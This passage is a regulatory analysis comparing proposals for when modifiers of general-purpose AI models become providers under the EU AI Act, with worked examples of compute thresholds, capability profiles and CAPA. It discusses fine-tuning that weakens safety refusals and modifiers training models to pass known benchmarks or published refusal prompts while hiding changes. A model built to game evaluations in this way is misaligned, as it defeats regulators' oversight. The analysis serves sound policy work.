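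The biology start-up would be bound, since it knows what it trained the model to do. The publisher would be bound because of its compute, but it might only have to register and show that A's safety case still holds, including for requests in Japanese. B is the difficult case because it didn't knowingly alter the safeguards and has no reason to suspect a problem unless A warned it.

That gives A an incentive to warn every modifier about every possible risk. A standard notice that any fine-tuning may weaken refusals would give every modifier a reason for concern, and the narrow test would become a broad one. As a partial remedy, Williams and colleagues suggest exempting modifiers who altered the safeguards if the original developer has shown that the model isn't dangerous even without them. If lawmakers extended that exemption to A's general warnings, the notices would matter only for very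 capable models.

The first question also leaves a gap. If the rules began at 10^25 FLOP, they would probably not cover Kimi K2.5, so Cursor would have no duties as its modifier even though it used more than 10^25 FLOP itself. Williams and colleagues accept that a weaker model could in theory become too dangerous if significantly improved, but they want duties on modifiers to reinforce the existing rules, not extend them to more models. A regulator could still cover Cursor by treating it as the original developer of a new model.

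### Choosing what to measure

A good criterion, according to Williams and colleagues, tracks risk closely, is easy to measure, is hard to game and doesn't cover too many people. None of the criteria they list does well on all four:

| Criterion | In its favour | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Modifier's revenue or staff | Easy to measure | Unrelated to the risk |
| Amount of fine-tuning data | Easy to measure | Misses small, harmful datasets, and a modifier can stop just below the limit |
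| Type of data, such as data on biological weapons | Closer to some risks | Hard to separate from ordinary biology |
| Whether safeguards changed | Closer to some risks | Doesn't show how much they changed |
| Improvement in ability | Tracks some risks well | Requires testing, and only after the modification |

A regulator could also exempt modifiers who start from a model whose developer monitors and limits modification. This would reward the use of well-controlled models, but it would disadvantage nearly all open-weight models, regardless of their risk.

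### Comparing the model before and after

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed. The study, written for the EU's Joint Research Centre, doesn't represent the Commission's position. According to the European Commission's *New JRC collection of external scientific reports* (2025), the series that includes the study informed the guidelines on general-purpose models. Those guidelines nevertheless use compute as their indicator.

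The method they prefer compares two "capability profiles". Testers give the original and the modified model the same tasks, graded by difficulty, and score each model in four broad areas. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* lists these as attention and scanning; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They then add up the differences. Suppose the original model scores 3.0, 3.5, 3.2 and 3.4, and the modified one scores 3.1, 3.9, 3.2 and 3.3:

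0.1 + 0.4 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6

If this distance exceeds a threshold, the modified model either counts as new or meets one of several conditions for being new. Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider using only the largest difference, here 0.4. They prefer the sum because successive changes add up when they affect different abilities or push the same ability in the same direction. The sum would help with chains of modifiers, which the one-third rule handles badly. If three companies in a row each moved the model 0.6 further from A's original, the final distance would be 1.8. But a regulator would still have to decide whether the third company should answer for the whole change.

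The other method compares answers to individual questions, using a measure called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA). Two good models often give the same answer simply because both are right, and CAPA corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose each model gets 80% of a four-option test right. If their answers were otherwise unrelated, they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they actually agree on 95%, CAPA is (0.95 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.86. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and a model that scored below a chosen threshold would count as new.

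The two methods can give different results. A capability profile shows broad changes, so it would probably miss the start-up's narrow new skill. CAPA could reveal that skill, but only if the testers included questions about pathogens. Neither method would reveal much about the publisher's model unless some of the tests were in Japanese.

Both tests would probably miss B's weakened refusals. A profile measures what a model can do, and B's model can do roughly what it could before. For CAPA, the study recommends using only the probabilities that a model gives to the listed answers, rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose that A's model has a 90% chance of refusing a question about a virus, and gives the three possible answers 8%, 1% and 1%. After rescaling, these become 80%, 10% and 10%. If B's version never refuses and gives the answers 80%, 10% and 10%, the two models look identical.

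Pacchiardi and colleagues aim to determine when a model has become a different one, and they don't claim to measure danger. A broad profile suits their purpose because the law defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can do. They acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same. B's case requires a way to measure tendencies, which they leave to future work.

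The study describes the testing as potentially "moderately burdensome". The researchers' own proposal for classifying general-purpose models uses the same profiles, so the original model's results might already exist, and the modifier would need to test only its own version. The study sets no threshold, treating that as a policy choice, and doesn't specify who should run the tests. If modifiers ran them, they could train a model to give the original's answers on well-known benchmarks and hide the change. Private questions would make this harder, but somebody would have to write them and keep them secret.

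Measurements that take less work could sometimes replace the tests. Regulators could apply one common method, such as quantisation, to several models at different strengths and measure how much each model's profile changes. If the strength reliably predicted the change, a modifier would only have to report that it had used, say, 4-bit weights. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest studying the most popular methods first. They warn that removing an ability is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

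### Compute plus a scan for consequences

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, keep the one-third threshold but add a second way for a modifier to become a provider. They first consider two simpler rules. A regulator could treat every fine-tune as substantial until tests show that the risks haven't materially changed. That fits the AI Act's emphasis on risk, but many small companies couldn't do the testing. Alternatively, a regulator could treat small modifications as harmless by default, as the Commission largely does, but even a little training can change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways.

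Under the combined test, a modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, or if a "consequence scan" reveals a major risk. The scan comes from failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice them. A modifier would do this analysis for its own change, considering the data it added and how people will use the modified model.

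Hacker and Holweg don't consider it a substantial modification to connect a model to an ordinary company archive, but they think connecting it to documents from a nuclear oversight agency probably is one. In their view, training on well-curated industrial data usually isn't substantial either, while training on news reports about named people is, because the model may start making false accusations. If a worker is injured because an AI maintenance assistant cited an outdated manual, they would leave the matter to tort law and the rules on high-risk systems, since tests of the model wouldn't find a mistake in the manual.

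The scan costs much less than full testing, and it would identify the start-up's pathogen training at once. The publisher would become a provider through its compute. For B, the result depends on what the scan covers. Discharge letters look harmless, so a scan of the data alone would find little. If B also has to consider that harmless data can weaken refusals, nearly every fine-tune of a very capable model carries a major risk, and the test becomes the stricter rule that the paper rejected.

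This problem is made worse by another part of the proposal, which treats a modification as insubstantial if it reduces several risks and increases only one, as long as the reduced risks matter most for the system's intended purpose. If B's training made the assistant more accurate and less biased, B could argue that the modification was insubstantial even though it weakened refusals about nerve agents. Schnurr notes that the intended purpose of a general-purpose model can be hard to discern, and Pacchiardi and colleagues think such models have none.

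Hacker and Holweg would also make each company test its own contribution, an approach they call "federated compliance". The original developer would test its model on standard benchmarks and publish the results, and the modifier would test its version in the setting where people will use it. Someone would keep a copy of the original model so that, after a harmful output, investigators could give both versions the same prompt many times. If only the modified version produced the output at a statistically significant rate, the modifier would be liable. If the original did too, the original developer would be liable, and if both companies contributed, they could share liability. Hacker and Holweg also recommend a database of models and modifications, and simpler compliance for small companies without reducing their liability.

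This would work well for the triage assistant, whose mistakes came partly from A's model and partly from B's records. It would work less well for refusals. B would test its assistant on hospital letters and probably never ask it about nerve agents. If a criminal later did and the assistant answered, the comparison would point to B alone, because A's version refuses, even though the dangerous knowledge came from A's training. Hacker and Holweg still leave room for claims against A if it failed to give adequate warnings or guard against foreseeable misuse.

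A modifier has a reason to scan leniently, because it decides what to record and finding a major risk would make it a provider. Hacker and Holweg also want anyone who becomes a provider this way to count as a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, which further weakens the incentive to report honestly. They could reply that a careless scan is risky too, since they expect courts to use the AI Act's duties when judging whether a company took reasonable care.

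Tests that add the modifier's training compute to the original developer's are harder for companies to evade by splitting a large training run. Hacker and Holweg report that the Commission's 2025 consultation document would have made a modifier responsible if its training took the combined total past 10^25 FLOP for the first time. They supported this rule, which would have closed the gap for models just below the threshold, but the final guidelines don't include it.

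They also propose a test that doesn't depend on modification, which would extend the AI Act's rule on putting one's own name on a high-risk system to general-purpose models. A firm called Prompt Company that offered its staff GPT-4 as "PromptCompany-GPT" would become the model's provider, but not if it called the model "UnicornGPT". A regulator could check this in seconds, but a company could quickly avoid the rule by picking a different name. The name affects whom users trust, but not whether the model is dangerous.

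### The three modifications under each test

| Test | Start-up adds a dangerous skill | Publisher adds Japanese | B weakens refusals unknowingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third rule | No | Yes | No |
| Three questions (Williams and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, but it may only have to show that A's safety case holds | Only if B had a warning or another reason for concern |
| Capability profile (Pacchiardi and colleagues) | Probably not | Only if tests include Japanese | No |
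| Answer-by-answer comparison (same study) | If the questions cover pathogens | Only if tests include Japanese | Probably not |
| Compute and consequence scan (Hacker and Holweg) | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the scan assumes |
| Every fine-tune substantial until tested | Yes | Until tests show no added risk | Yes, if the tests cover refusals |

"Yes" means that the modifier would take on duties. These are readings of the proposals, since nobody has tried them on real cases.

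Only the strictest rule deals reliably with B, because it makes every modifier test. That may be less of a burden than Hacker and Holweg fear if the required test is narrow. Suppose A published 3,000 prompts that its model should refuse, and every modifier had to run them. At about 500 tokens each, that is 1.5 million tokens. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so the test would need roughly a tenth of the compute that B used for fine-tuning. The answers would still have to be judged, but software could do much of that.

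Aviation rules in the US and the EU similarly require a company that modifies a certified aircraft to show how the change affects the whole aircraft, not only the new part. Williams and colleagues point out that minor changes get lighter treatment, while a fundamental redesign may need a new certificate. Likewise, all model modifiers could run a short refusal test, and only those whose results had clearly worsened or who had added dangerous data would need to run full evaluations.

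A dishonest modifier could train its model to refuse only the published prompts. A could keep some prompts secret and run them itself, but B would then have to give A access to a model that may have learned from patient records. An independent tester could hold and run the secret prompts instead, but this would cost more. Like all the other tests, this one would miss a modifier who works in secret.
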